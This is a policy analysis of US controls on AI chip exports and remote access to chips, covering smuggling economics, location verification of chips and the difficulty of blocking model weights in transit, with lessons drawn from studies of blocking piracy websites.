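One such replacement, renting chips in the United States, is lawful. According to the National Law Review, the rule does not cover it because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company might therefore move its work from Malaysia to Texas, although US authorities could monitor or restrict it more easily there. Firms could also use more Chinese-made chips or go back to buying smuggled ones, since closing the rental market makes smuggling more attractive.

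The worldwide limit has some of the strengths of an upstream control because it applies to sales by a small number of chip and server makers and doesn't rely on a transit country to enforce it. But these suppliers need accurate information about what happens after the sale, and much of it will come from data centres with a financial interest in what they report.

### The first two weeks

Nvidia reportedly went further than the rule required. The Financial Times reported on November 26 that Dell, Super Micro and other server makers had told customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (HeadTopics, *Nvidia halts server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia*, 2026).

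One of the Financial Times' sources described Nvidia's pause on advanced chip orders in Southeast Asia as a stopgap until the government explained how to get a licence. US-owned data centres appeared to be exempt, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). While it lasts, the pause turns a licence requirement into a near-ban, even for data centres with no Chinese customers. It doesn't affect chips that have already arrived.

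The United States also put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, on November 23. The six include Megaspeed's parent company Swiftdata and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions. Suppliers now need a licence to send the seven companies anything US export rules cover, and BIS will normally refuse, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

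The US blacklisting of Megaspeed may make little difference to its supply of new chips. Nvidia had already put the company on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after US investigators asked for its sales records, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed keeps its existing chips, but it could now find it harder to get replacement parts and other equipment.

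Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, argues that the listing is largely ineffective. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports that BIS did not extend the listing to foreign-made products based on US technology, and that Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. McGuire may be overstating the problem, because BIS kept a separate worldwide rule that brings many foreign-made AI chips under US law. Megaspeed would also need a licence under the new five-country rule.

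Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman thinks it probably means more than 12 million TPP. Data centres that continue without a licence may face restrictions on future supplies, but WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't clearly identify which existing prohibition the licences would lift. A data centre that already has all the chips it needs might therefore risk keeping its Chinese customers without a licence.

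The uncertainty has already disrupted financing. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Some of Aolani's bankers have stopped issuing about $500 million in credit, and ByteDance may drop the deal, according to the Financial Times report. At the average of $34,000 per chip that Megaspeed paid, $500 million would buy nearly 15,000 chips. That is about 20 times the limit, even if the chips were no faster than H100s.

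Lenders could reduce displacement, much as banks did when they refused payments for trade with Russia. A data centre in a sixth country may still need a loan, and the worldwide limit threatens its income if it relies on Chinese customers. Katten advises lenders to check that borrowers comply with export rules and to treat a breach as a possible default.

### Has the demand moved to other countries?

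There was little sign of this by early December. Chinese AI companies had tried to secure overseas capacity before the rule appeared, according to a Reuters report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). This could raise rentals just before the rule and lower them just after, even if the rule had no lasting effect.

HeadTopics' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Southeast Asia Amid US Export Crackdown* reports that sellers were also trying to get rid of stock intended for data centres with Chinese customers, including thousands of B300 chips. The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to 223 of these chips, so even 2,000 would be about nine times the limit. The report suggests that some planned deliveries will not happen, but doesn't say where the chips will go. Buyers could put them in data centres for non-Chinese customers, move them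 to another country or smuggle them into China.

The Information reported before the announcement that the licence requirement would cover Norway and South Africa, but the final list left them out. Both may be worth watching, although their absence doesn't show that Chinese firms are moving there, and the worldwide limit still applies to data centres in both countries.

Trade figures for November and December won't be enough to answer the question either. Shipments already in transit on November 19 can continue under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days. After that, a fall in server exports to the five countries could reflect Nvidia's temporary halt more than the licence requirement. A better test would compare the total computing power available to Chinese firms before and after the February deadline, but no government publishes that figure.

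### Arguments for and against the rule

According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, the Commerce Department argues that remote access to chips should face similar limits to physical access because cloud computing has made the chip controls easier to get around. If the aim is to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI companies, it makes little sense to stop a company from buying 10,000 chips but let it rent them abroad.

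Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a November social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese companies can't lawfully import these chips, so if he is right, the four companies must have rented them or obtained them illegally. His post is much weaker evidence than company or customs records would be.

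Cloud companies object mainly to how the government introduced the rule. "No one knows how to apply for this license", one executive told the Financial Times. Many companies had also relied on earlier BIS advice that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS now says some of these rentals have needed a licence since 2023, and it has asked companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

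BIS may also lack the legal authority to regulate rentals. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly grant this authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule. A successful legal challenge would probably threaten the control on data-centre services more than the five-country licence, because BIS has long regulated hardware shipments.

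The government was apparently also divided over the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another agency write a BIS rule. BIS will have to process licences and investigate breaches under a policy it may not have wanted.

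Nvidia, which has a clear commercial interest in the issue, lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long said that selling to Chinese firms keeps them dependent on American technology. Losing rented Nvidia chips would give these firms another reason to switch to Chinese ones, as Beijing already wants them to. That could weaken US influence over time, but the firms would not immediately have an equal replacement unless Chinese manufacturers could supply enough comparable chips.

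Host governments' main concern is investment. Malaysia could suffer most, since data centres make up a large share of its approved investment and many of them serve Chinese customers. The licence requirement also affects Malaysian companies that want chips for their own use, but US-owned competitors there don't need one if their suppliers report the sales to BIS.

But the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions or more Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Those disclosures could help officials notice missing chips, but they wouldn't identify remote users unless Malaysia also required data centres to name their customers.

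## Are AI chips easier to stop in transit than other goods?

Malaysia's planned disclosures would help officials find missing chips only if they could match the paperwork to the hardware. That is more realistic for AI chips than for most restricted goods, because few companies make them and each chip can be individually identified. But these features mostly help governments control chips before shipment or after installation, and an AI server in transit is no easier to stop than other valuable freight.

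| | AI chips | Cocaine | Battlefield electronics | Aircraft parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few designers, one dominant foundry | Many growers in three main countries | Many chipmakers | Few manufacturers, many dealers |
| Value per kilogram | About $2,000 in a server, $25,000 as a loose card | $40,000 wholesale in the US in 1985 | Varies widely | About $2,000 for an engine |
| Useful quantity | About 29,000 to train a very large model in 100 days | Any amount | A small number per weapon | Often one |
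| Traceability | Serial number and built-in cryptographic key | Very little | Usually weak | Serial numbers |
| Servicing | About 0.45% of chips replaced a year | None | Little | Regular overhauls |
| Substitutes | Chinese chips, in short supply | Cocaine from other growers | Chinese parts for some uses | Few |
| Sensitivity to price | Not measured; some buyers paid about 50% extra | Elasticity of about −0.5 | Probably low | Probably low for a grounded aircraft |

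The values per kilogram are rough calculations. Megaspeed's imports averaged $34,000 per chip, so a server with eight chips contains about $272,000 worth of chips, or about $2,100 per kilogram if it weighs 130 kilograms. A loose card weighs a little over a kilogram, and the chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities averaged about $30,000 each. The engine figure is based on the $5.75 million engine sold to S7 and an assumed weight of 2.5 to 3 tonnes.

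The 29,000 chips are H100s that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, and the model needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Financial Times reported the 50% premium in 2025.

### What makes chips easier to control

TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. No coca grower has a comparable share. Governments that can influence TSMC and a few chip designers can therefore act close to the minimum cut, before routes branch. Control at that point still depends on knowing who the customer is. CSIS also reports an allegation that the Chinese technology company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC.

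Control over AI chips weakens as they move away from the factory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes only a few major distributors but a worldwide network of small resellers. Under US law, Nvidia and server makers aren't responsible for what a reseller does unless they know it intends to divert the chips, though they must investigate warning signs. BIS can fine foreign resellers without another government's help, but the Justice Department needs to have them extradited to put them on trial.

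Serial numbers help investigators trace hardware back to its buyer, as when Gigabyte traced the Shanghai rack to a Malaysian customer. But the labels are easy to copy. According to the Super Micro indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald describe, the conspirators showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels after the real servers had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

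Modern AI chips also each contain a unique cryptographic key, which they can use to prove their identity without revealing the key. Switching on the replicas and requesting this proof would have exposed them.

The number of chips needed for a large training run also helps enforcement. At 130 kilograms for every eight chips, 29,000 chips would weigh about 470 tonnes, more than three times the cocaine that arrived in a year in Reuter and colleagues' simulation. A data centre running them would need about 58 megawatts of electricity and be hard to hide, but finding one in China wouldn't give US officials any way to recover the chips. Inspections outside China can be more useful. For example, if an inspection finds that a company's building has room for only 5,000 of the 29,000 chips it bought, the rest must be elsewhere.

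This advantage is smaller for buyers who need fewer chips. A university can do useful research with a few servers, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, large quantities have also reached China.

Cutting off maintenance would probably harm installed chips far less than it has harmed Russia's aircraft. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a cluster of 29,000 chips with no spares would lose about 130 a year, or just over 2% in five years. Smuggled chips may fail more often if their owners install or cool them badly.

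Software support could matter more if chips needed regular permission to keep working. Nvidia's chips don't currently need this, so a buyer who loses access to updates still has a working chip.

### What makes chips easier to reroute

Distance adds little to the cost of smuggling a server. If air freight costs $10 a kilogram, flying a 130-kilogram server with $272,000 worth of chips costs $1,300, or about 0.5% of the chips' value. A second flight through another country would add about the same amount. The intermediaries' fees and the risk of losing the shipment matter far more.

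Chips also travel through the same airports as a large lawful trade. A customs officer who finds cocaine knows immediately it is illegal, but one who finds an AI server has to work out where it is going, who will use it and whether the exporter has a permit. Smugglers can also relabel goods in a warehouse, a weakness that the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy identifies in Singapore's system. Any data centre in China with enough power and cooling can use a smuggled server, so smugglers don't need to find a particular buyer in advance.

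Buyers may tolerate a higher chip price because chips are only part of what a data centre costs. They also pay for the building, cooling, networking and electricity. If those costs stay the same:

Rise in total cost = chips' share of total cost × rise in chip price

If chips account for 60% of a data centre's total cost, a 20% rise in their price makes the data centre cost 12% more. If they account for 40%, it costs 8% more. These shares are illustrative, and the true share depends on the chips, the site and how many years of electricity the total includes.

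If its total cost rose by 12%, a company with a fixed budget would buy about 11% less computing power. A company whose demand has an elasticity of −0.5 with respect to total cost would buy only 5.5% less. If chips are 60% of total cost, a 50% premium on chips would raise the total by 30%, and the fixed-budget company would buy 23% less.

Scarcity can also push buyers towards rented chips. Carmen Li, founder of the data company Silicon Data, told S&P Global (2025) that cloud prices in the region rose when China's access to the H100 was restricted, as customers competed for a smaller pool of chips. She gave no figures, but her account fits the growth of remote access in Southeast Asia.

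### Checking buyers and data centres

Customer checks happen before a chip is shipped. Exporters already collect documents to confirm that a buyer isn't a front for a restricted company. Avellar and Grunewald recommend stronger checks that use specialised software to search corporate filings for hidden owners. They rate these checks moderately effective because a genuine company can pass every one and then resell the chips. Nvidia has cut its list of authorised customers in Asia and sent inspectors to see whether the customers' businesses were real, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*.

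Inspections after delivery can catch what customer checks miss, but BIS has little capacity to carry them out. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, about 0.2% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026. That money has to cover every type of good BIS controls, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt it would fully close the resource gap. They suggest letting accredited private auditors do some of the inspections, though no accreditation system exists yet.

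Inspectors also need to know which chips should be at a site. BIS's export records show what a company has received, but not what it still has, and BIS's ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs.

Video inspections cost less than site visits but are easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate a convincing live feed. An inspector can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

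Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If a share m of the owner's chips is missing and BIS requests n of them at random, the chance that it picks at least one missing chip is approximately:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>

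Nvidia's count at Megaspeed left about 37% of Megaspeed's imported chips unaccounted for. If that share of a company's chips were missing, ten requests from BIS would have a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 5% were missing, BIS would need about 60 requests for a 95% chance. Checking a small sample can therefore expose large-scale diversion, though it would often miss the theft of a few chips.

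The proposal has practical problems. BIS would need a complete register, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake. Someone in Shanghai could also fly a chip back to Malaysia within 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring owners to use an established courier such as DHL, which would make it harder to hide where the chip was sent from.

### Measuring distance by response time

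Location verification offers a way to check many chips without visiting them. The most promising method measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a "landmark" server, whose location is known:

1. The landmark sends the chip a message that the chip couldn't have predicted.
2. The chip signs its answer with its cryptographic key.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.
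4. Half of that time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the greatest possible distance to the chip.

Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. So if T is the one-way time in milliseconds and D is the greatest possible distance in kilometres:

D = T × 200

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses real internet measurements to show how signal delay limits how far away a chip can be. A signal takes 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way between data centres in Tokyo and Osaka. A chip that responds this quickly to a landmark server in Osaka can be at most 933 kilometres away, which rules out China. From Shanghai the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds, so the limit is 4,848 kilometres. A delay that long gives investigators a reason to look,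 though it doesn't prove the chip is in China.

A slow response is weak evidence that a chip is in the wrong place. Internet traffic often takes an indirect path, so a chip can fail the test even when it is where it should be. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, about as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart.

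*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that responses from several landmark servers can narrow down a chip's location. According to IAPS, these methods are generally accurate to between 10 and 1,000 kilometres, depending on the algorithm and where the landmarks are. GPS is much more precise, but researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and satellite signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre.

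The precision needed depends on how far from China the chip is supposed to be. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 kilometres from the nearest part of China, so a landmark there could rule out China as the location of any chip that responds within about 9 milliseconds one way. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the border, which light in fibre covers in less than a millisecond, so chips there would need a landmark very close by.

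IAPS thinks a few dozen landmark servers would be enough to confirm that a chip is not in China, which is simpler than locating it anywhere in the world. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 could locate chips accurately worldwide. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run.

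### How smugglers could defeat it

Smugglers can easily delay a chip's response. In one study that IAPS cites, researchers used added delays to move a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. Such delays matter less if the only aim is to rule out China, because they make the chip look further from the landmark and so more suspicious.

Making an answer arrive sooner is harder. Smugglers could rent dark fibre, which is unused cable that avoids the delays of the public internet. IAPS estimates that a link between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland might cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Such a link could fool a system calibrated to ordinary internet delays, but the signal still can't travel faster than light in fibre.

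A radio or laser link through the air or space could exceed that limit. Officials could allow for such links by using the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, but this would raise the Tokyo chip's greatest possible distance from Osaka from 933 to about 1,400 kilometres. Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so the test could no longer rule out Shanghai. IAPS warns that more than half of lawful chips might fail the test under this stricter limit. Putting a landmark in Tokyo itself would help.

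The smuggler could also fake the chip's identity. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key that identifies the chip. A computer in Malaysia could then use the key to answer location checks in place of a chip in Shanghai. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

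Even a perfect location-checking system would miss some diversion. It can't follow a shipment, because a chip can't respond while it is in a box or a warehouse. A smuggler could also keep a chip disconnected from the landmarks once it reaches China. Officials would notice that the chip had stopped responding and could ask its last registered owner to explain, but this might not deter a reseller who can close one company and open another. Location checks also can't identify who is renting a chip, so a chip in Johor would pass even if a restricted Chinese company was using it.

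The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* opposes location checks, calling them brittle and untested at scale and arguing that adding security mechanisms could make chips easier to attack. The concern about scale is reasonable, although researchers have demonstrated the basic method on H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The security risk depends partly on what the mechanism can do, since one that only reports a chip's location gives an attacker much less power than one that can switch the chip off.

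### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a mechanism for tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on December 3 to include the measure in the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already approved its inclusion. The bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

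The Act may not lead to location checks on every chip. A July 2025 draft, House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also have accepted regular site audits or certificates from US-headquartered companies that keep control of their chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) describes similar options in the bill as it stood in November. If exporters can choose, many may prefer paperwork, which is easier to forge than a location check. But Infobae also reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found response-time checks to be the cheapest option, so exporters could choose them to save money.

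The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

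In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software for data centres that want to monitor their chips. On November 30, 2026, the company said that some specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. The software can verify a chip's identity and location for US government audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery.

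The software covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported. It also doesn't send data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. The software's value therefore depends on whether the cloud companies run it on all their chips and whether anyone checks the results.

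The Chip Security Act would not let officials disable a chip they found in the wrong place. Foster plans to propose a bill next year that would add this kind of control by requiring each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect. A smuggled chip might then stop being useful, whatever its route. But the system would also give the United States power over lawful customers' data centres, and those customers might buy other chips to avoid that.

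### Chinese chips

The main alternative is a chip made in China, which doesn't have to cross a border. Suppose that closing a route reduces imports by the equivalent of 100,000 H100s a year, after displacement to other routes, and Chinese manufacturers respond by producing 30,000 more H100-equivalents than they otherwise would have. The closure has reduced smuggling, but China has lost only 70,000 H100-equivalents of computing power a year.

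Chinese manufacturers apparently can't respond this much in the short term. Tom's Hardware reports that a technology executive told the Financial Times that every domestic supplier had sold out and that buyers were considering less powerful chips. If factories are already producing all they can, a new shortage of Nvidia chips won't immediately increase Chinese output. Quality is also a constraint. The Institute for Progress has said that Huawei can't produce a chip comparable to the H200 until at least late 2027, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia's China Shipments Hit New Hurdle As US Imposes Security Review*. That forecast appears to date from around the end of 2025, and Nvidia has released faster chips since the H200.

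Over several years, restrictions could make Chinese chips more competitive, because manufacturers with guaranteed customers can afford to expand and improve. Beijing is already encouraging this by keeping H200s out, and tighter smuggling controls would add to the effect. How much they would add is uncertain, because Chinese companies would have strong reasons to develop their own chips even if smuggling were easy.

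The United States can slow this substitution by restricting the equipment that Chinese factories need. The Match Act, which lawmakers also agreed to put in the defence bill, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to limit sales of advanced chipmaking tools, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. An earlier version would have barred companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML from servicing certain machines already in China. The latest version allows this with US permission, Eastland reports. Control over maintenance may give more leverage over chipmaking machines than over AI chips, because the machines depend more on their manufacturers' engineers and parts.

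## Can any transit point stop model weights?

The 29,000 chips in a large training cluster weigh about 470 tonnes, but the model they produce can fit on a drive the size of a phone. A customs officer who opens a crate can see that it contains servers, but has little chance of recognising a model on a laptop. The model's holder can also send it over the internet instead of carrying it across a border.

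### How long a copy takes

The size of a model's weights depends on how many there are and how many bytes each one takes up. One trillion weights at one byte each make 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send them is:

Transfer time in seconds = number of weights × bytes per weight × 8 ÷ bits per second

A 10-gigabit-per-second link, which is modest for a data centre, would move that terabyte in about 13 minutes. A 100-megabit-per-second connection, which many homes have, would take about 22 hours.

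| Model | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 gigabit | At 100 megabits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights, 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours | 44 hours |
| 1 trillion weights, 1 byte each | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 trillion weights, half a byte each | 0.5 terabytes | 7 minutes | 1.1 hours | 11 hours |
| 100 billion weights, 1 byte each | 0.1 terabytes | 80 seconds | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |

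Real transfers take somewhat longer because other traffic shares the link. Developers can also shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely, though this usually reduces its quality somewhat. Even the slowest transfer in the table takes less than two days.

Inspecting traffic in transit would not help much. An encrypted model looks like any other encrypted file. A network operator could notice a terabyte transfer, but film studios, laboratories and cloud companies routinely send that much.

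### One success is enough

Because the sender keeps the original and the recipient can make more copies, a partial block affects weights very differently from chips. Suppose that a control stops 90% of attempts. If smugglers try to send 1,000 chips one at a time, about 100 arrive, and the control has cut the supply by 90%. But someone who wants a model's weights needs only one attempt to succeed. If a control stops each attempt with probability b, and the attempts are independent, then after n attempts:

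Chance that at least one copy arrives = 1 − b<sup>n</sup>

If a control blocks 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% after 10 attempts and 90% after 22. If it blocks 99%, the chance is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. Real attempts aren't fully independent. The owner of the weights may discover the first attempt and fix the weakness, which would make later attempts harder, or a method that works once may keep working.

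A blocked transfer also costs the sender very little, so enforcement that works like a tax has little effect. In the earlier Malaysian example, a smuggler broke even when the authorities seized a third of the servers. If making another copy of a file costs $1 and a buyer will pay $150, the authorities would have to stop more than 99% of copies to make the trade unprofitable.

The earlier formula for net reduction doesn't suit weights either, since one copy can supply everyone. A block that lets a few copies through may only delay the weights' spread.

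### Blocking piracy websites

Like model weights, films and broadcasts can be copied without limit, and governments have more experience of blocking them. Britain is a useful test because its courts ordered internet providers to block one piracy site in 2012 and many more over the next two years. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compares the effects of each round of blocking.

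The first order covered The Pirate Bay, then the most popular piracy site in the country, with a reported 3.7 million users. Later orders added 19 video sites in November 2013 and 53 in November 2014. The six internet providers that had to comply served about 98% of the market. They stopped directing customers to the blocked addresses, but the pirated films stayed online.

Danaher and colleagues used records from a company that pays people to let it monitor their browsing. For 2014, they had data on 24,620 people. For the earlier blocks, the company released only averages for ten groups of at least 200 people each, with people sorted mainly by how often they had used the blocked sites.

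Since the blocks applied to nearly everyone, the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared heavy users of The Pirate Bay, whom the block affected most, with people who used it little or not at all. If the block pushed people to other piracy sites, heavy users' visits to those sites should have increased relative to light users' visits.

| | May 2012 | November 2013 | November 2014 |
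|---|---|---|---|
| Sites blocked | 1 | 19 | 53 |
| Fall in visits to blocked sites | 80–95% | 80–90% | 88% |
| Effect on visits to other piracy sites | Rose | Fell for some types | Fell |
| Effect on use of virtual private networks | Rose | Rose | Unclear |
| Effect on visits to paid streaming sites | No lasting rise | Up 8% | Up 7–12% |

(A virtual private network, or VPN, lets users appear to be in another country and so get around a national block. The increases in the last row are for people who had used the blocked sites.)

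The 2012 block greatly reduced visits to The Pirate Bay but did not lead people to pay for films. The site's heaviest users turned to other sites and, to a small extent, VPNs. Each extra monthly visit to The Pirate Bay before the block was associated with a 0.22% larger increase in visits to other torrent sites, which help people download files from each other.

The data are less clear than the result suggests about how much of the lost traffic moved to other sites. Among the people who had used The Pirate Bay most, monthly visits to it fell from 231 to 12 per person, while visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103, replacing only a tenth of the lost visits. Piracy was also declining among lighter users, and allowing for that trend raises the share replaced to roughly a fifth.

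Actual displacement could have been much higher, because one visit can lead to many downloads and the researchers may have missed some new copies of the site. But these counts don't show that all of the trade moved elsewhere, even though the Pirate Bay block is often cited as an example of a useless one.

Blocking many sites worked better. In 2014, each additional monthly visit to the blocked sites before the block was associated with about 1% more visits to paid sites than would otherwise have occurred. Visits to unblocked piracy sites also fell, but heavy users had been visiting those sites less even before the block, so Danaher and colleagues make no claim about the size of that fall.

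They think the larger blocks worked by making piracy inconvenient. A person who loses one site probably knows another, but someone who loses 19 or 53 may have to find an unfamiliar one, learn to use it and risk downloading a virus. Fear of punishment seems a less likely explanation, because it should have reduced visits to every type of piracy site, and in 2013 visits fell only for "cyberlockers", which store films. Some of the blocked sites had linked to films on cyberlockers, so blocking them made those films harder to find.

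A rise of 7–12% meant only about 0.16 to 0.25 extra visits to paid sites per person each month. The study followed people for three months after each block, which was too short to show whether they eventually found new sources. The researchers' university programme received gifts from the film industry's trade association, though they say it had no control over the work. *Website Blocking Revisited*, an earlier paper by Smith, Danaher and Telang on the 2014 blocks, warned that blocking more sites may bring diminishing returns, because the remaining pirates may be less willing to pay.

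### Removing the site or the files

Closing a site doesn't necessarily work better than blocking it. In 2011 German authorities shut down kino.to, a popular site that linked to pirated films on other servers. *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2015) found that piracy fell significantly, but only briefly. New sites appeared quickly, and users could switch to them easily.

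The later version of that research, *Catch Me If You Can*, compared the browsing of 20,000 people in Germany and three other countries. It found that the shutdown did little to reduce piracy or encourage people to use licensed services. The market also split among more sites, which Aguiar and colleagues thought would make it harder to disrupt again. A government that closed one site for sharing model weights could face the same problem.

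The shutdown of Megaupload in 2012 had more effect, because that site stored the files themselves. It held over 25 petabytes (25,000 terabytes) of mostly pirated material. One study that Danaher and colleagues review found that digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5–8.5% after it closed. The closure also broke links on many other sites, and replacing so much material would have been expensive.

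This supports controlling files at their source, but it offers little support for trying to remove weights once they have spread. Copying 25 petabytes at 10 gigabits a second takes about 231 days, while restoring a deleted one-terabyte model at that speed takes 13 minutes if anyone still has a copy.

### Blocking Russian broadcasters

A block that depends on many governments and companies may have gaps from the start. In March 2022 the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from distributing content in its territory, including online. In *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media*, Kristoff, Resing and colleagues (2024) tested how internet providers carried out that ban and a later one on three television channels.

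Most providers that complied used the domain name system (DNS) to block RT. DNS is a directory that matches each website's name to the numerical address of its server. A provider can remove RT's entry, but RT's server still works. Kristoff and colleagues ran automated tests from university networks, data centres and volunteers' connections to see where each attempt to reach a site failed.

Enforcement varied widely between and within countries. Of the networks the researchers saw blocking RT's main site, 77% had started within three months. But public DNS services rarely enforced the ban, so a user could often get around it by changing one setting. The authorities also failed to stop mirror sites, which carry the same content at a different address.

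Kristoff and colleagues conclude that the sanctions had a "distinctly limited impact on information flows". They think the ban did reduce traffic to the outlets, but they tested whether people could reach the sites, not how many did, so the study can't show how much of RT's audience moved to mirrors.

### Why weights are harder to block

The British blocks changed behaviour mainly because many users didn't care enough to look for another site. A laboratory or intelligence service that wants a leading model's weights has a far stronger motive and much more skill. The extra searching that led casual viewers to switch to Netflix would hardly delay it.

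Blocking also required authority over the users' internet providers. British courts could give orders to British providers, and each EU country dealt with the companies in its own territory. The United States can't order Chinese internet providers to keep American weights out, and the Chinese government has no obvious reason to help.

Those blocks also relied on lists of known public addresses. People who exchange stolen weights privately don't need a public site, so officials would have no address to list. Blocking all large data transfers between two countries would be more effective, but it would stop a great deal of lawful business, and people could still carry the weights on a drive or send them through a third country.

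### Weights that anyone can download

Many weights cross borders because their owners publish them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, and in July Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2, which has one trillion weights. OpenAI, which keeps its leading models closed, published the weights of two smaller ones that August.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, blocking a transit point can't contain them, because people download the files from public websites, store them on their own machines and upload modified versions. The developer can delete the original page but can't recall the copies, so any decision to restrict an open-weight model has to come before publication.

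Open-weight models also cross borders in both directions. A control designed to keep American weights out of China does not restrict models that Chinese companies publish, and Chinese companies can build on American open models without stealing anything. If an open model is nearly as good as a closed one, keeping the closed weights secret protects only the small difference in capability.

### Stolen weights

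Theft matters most for models that companies keep closed. The clearest public example of weights escaping their owner's control is the 2023 leak of Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta had shared the weights only with approved researchers, but within about two weeks one of them, or someone with access to their copy, posted the weights online for anyone to download.

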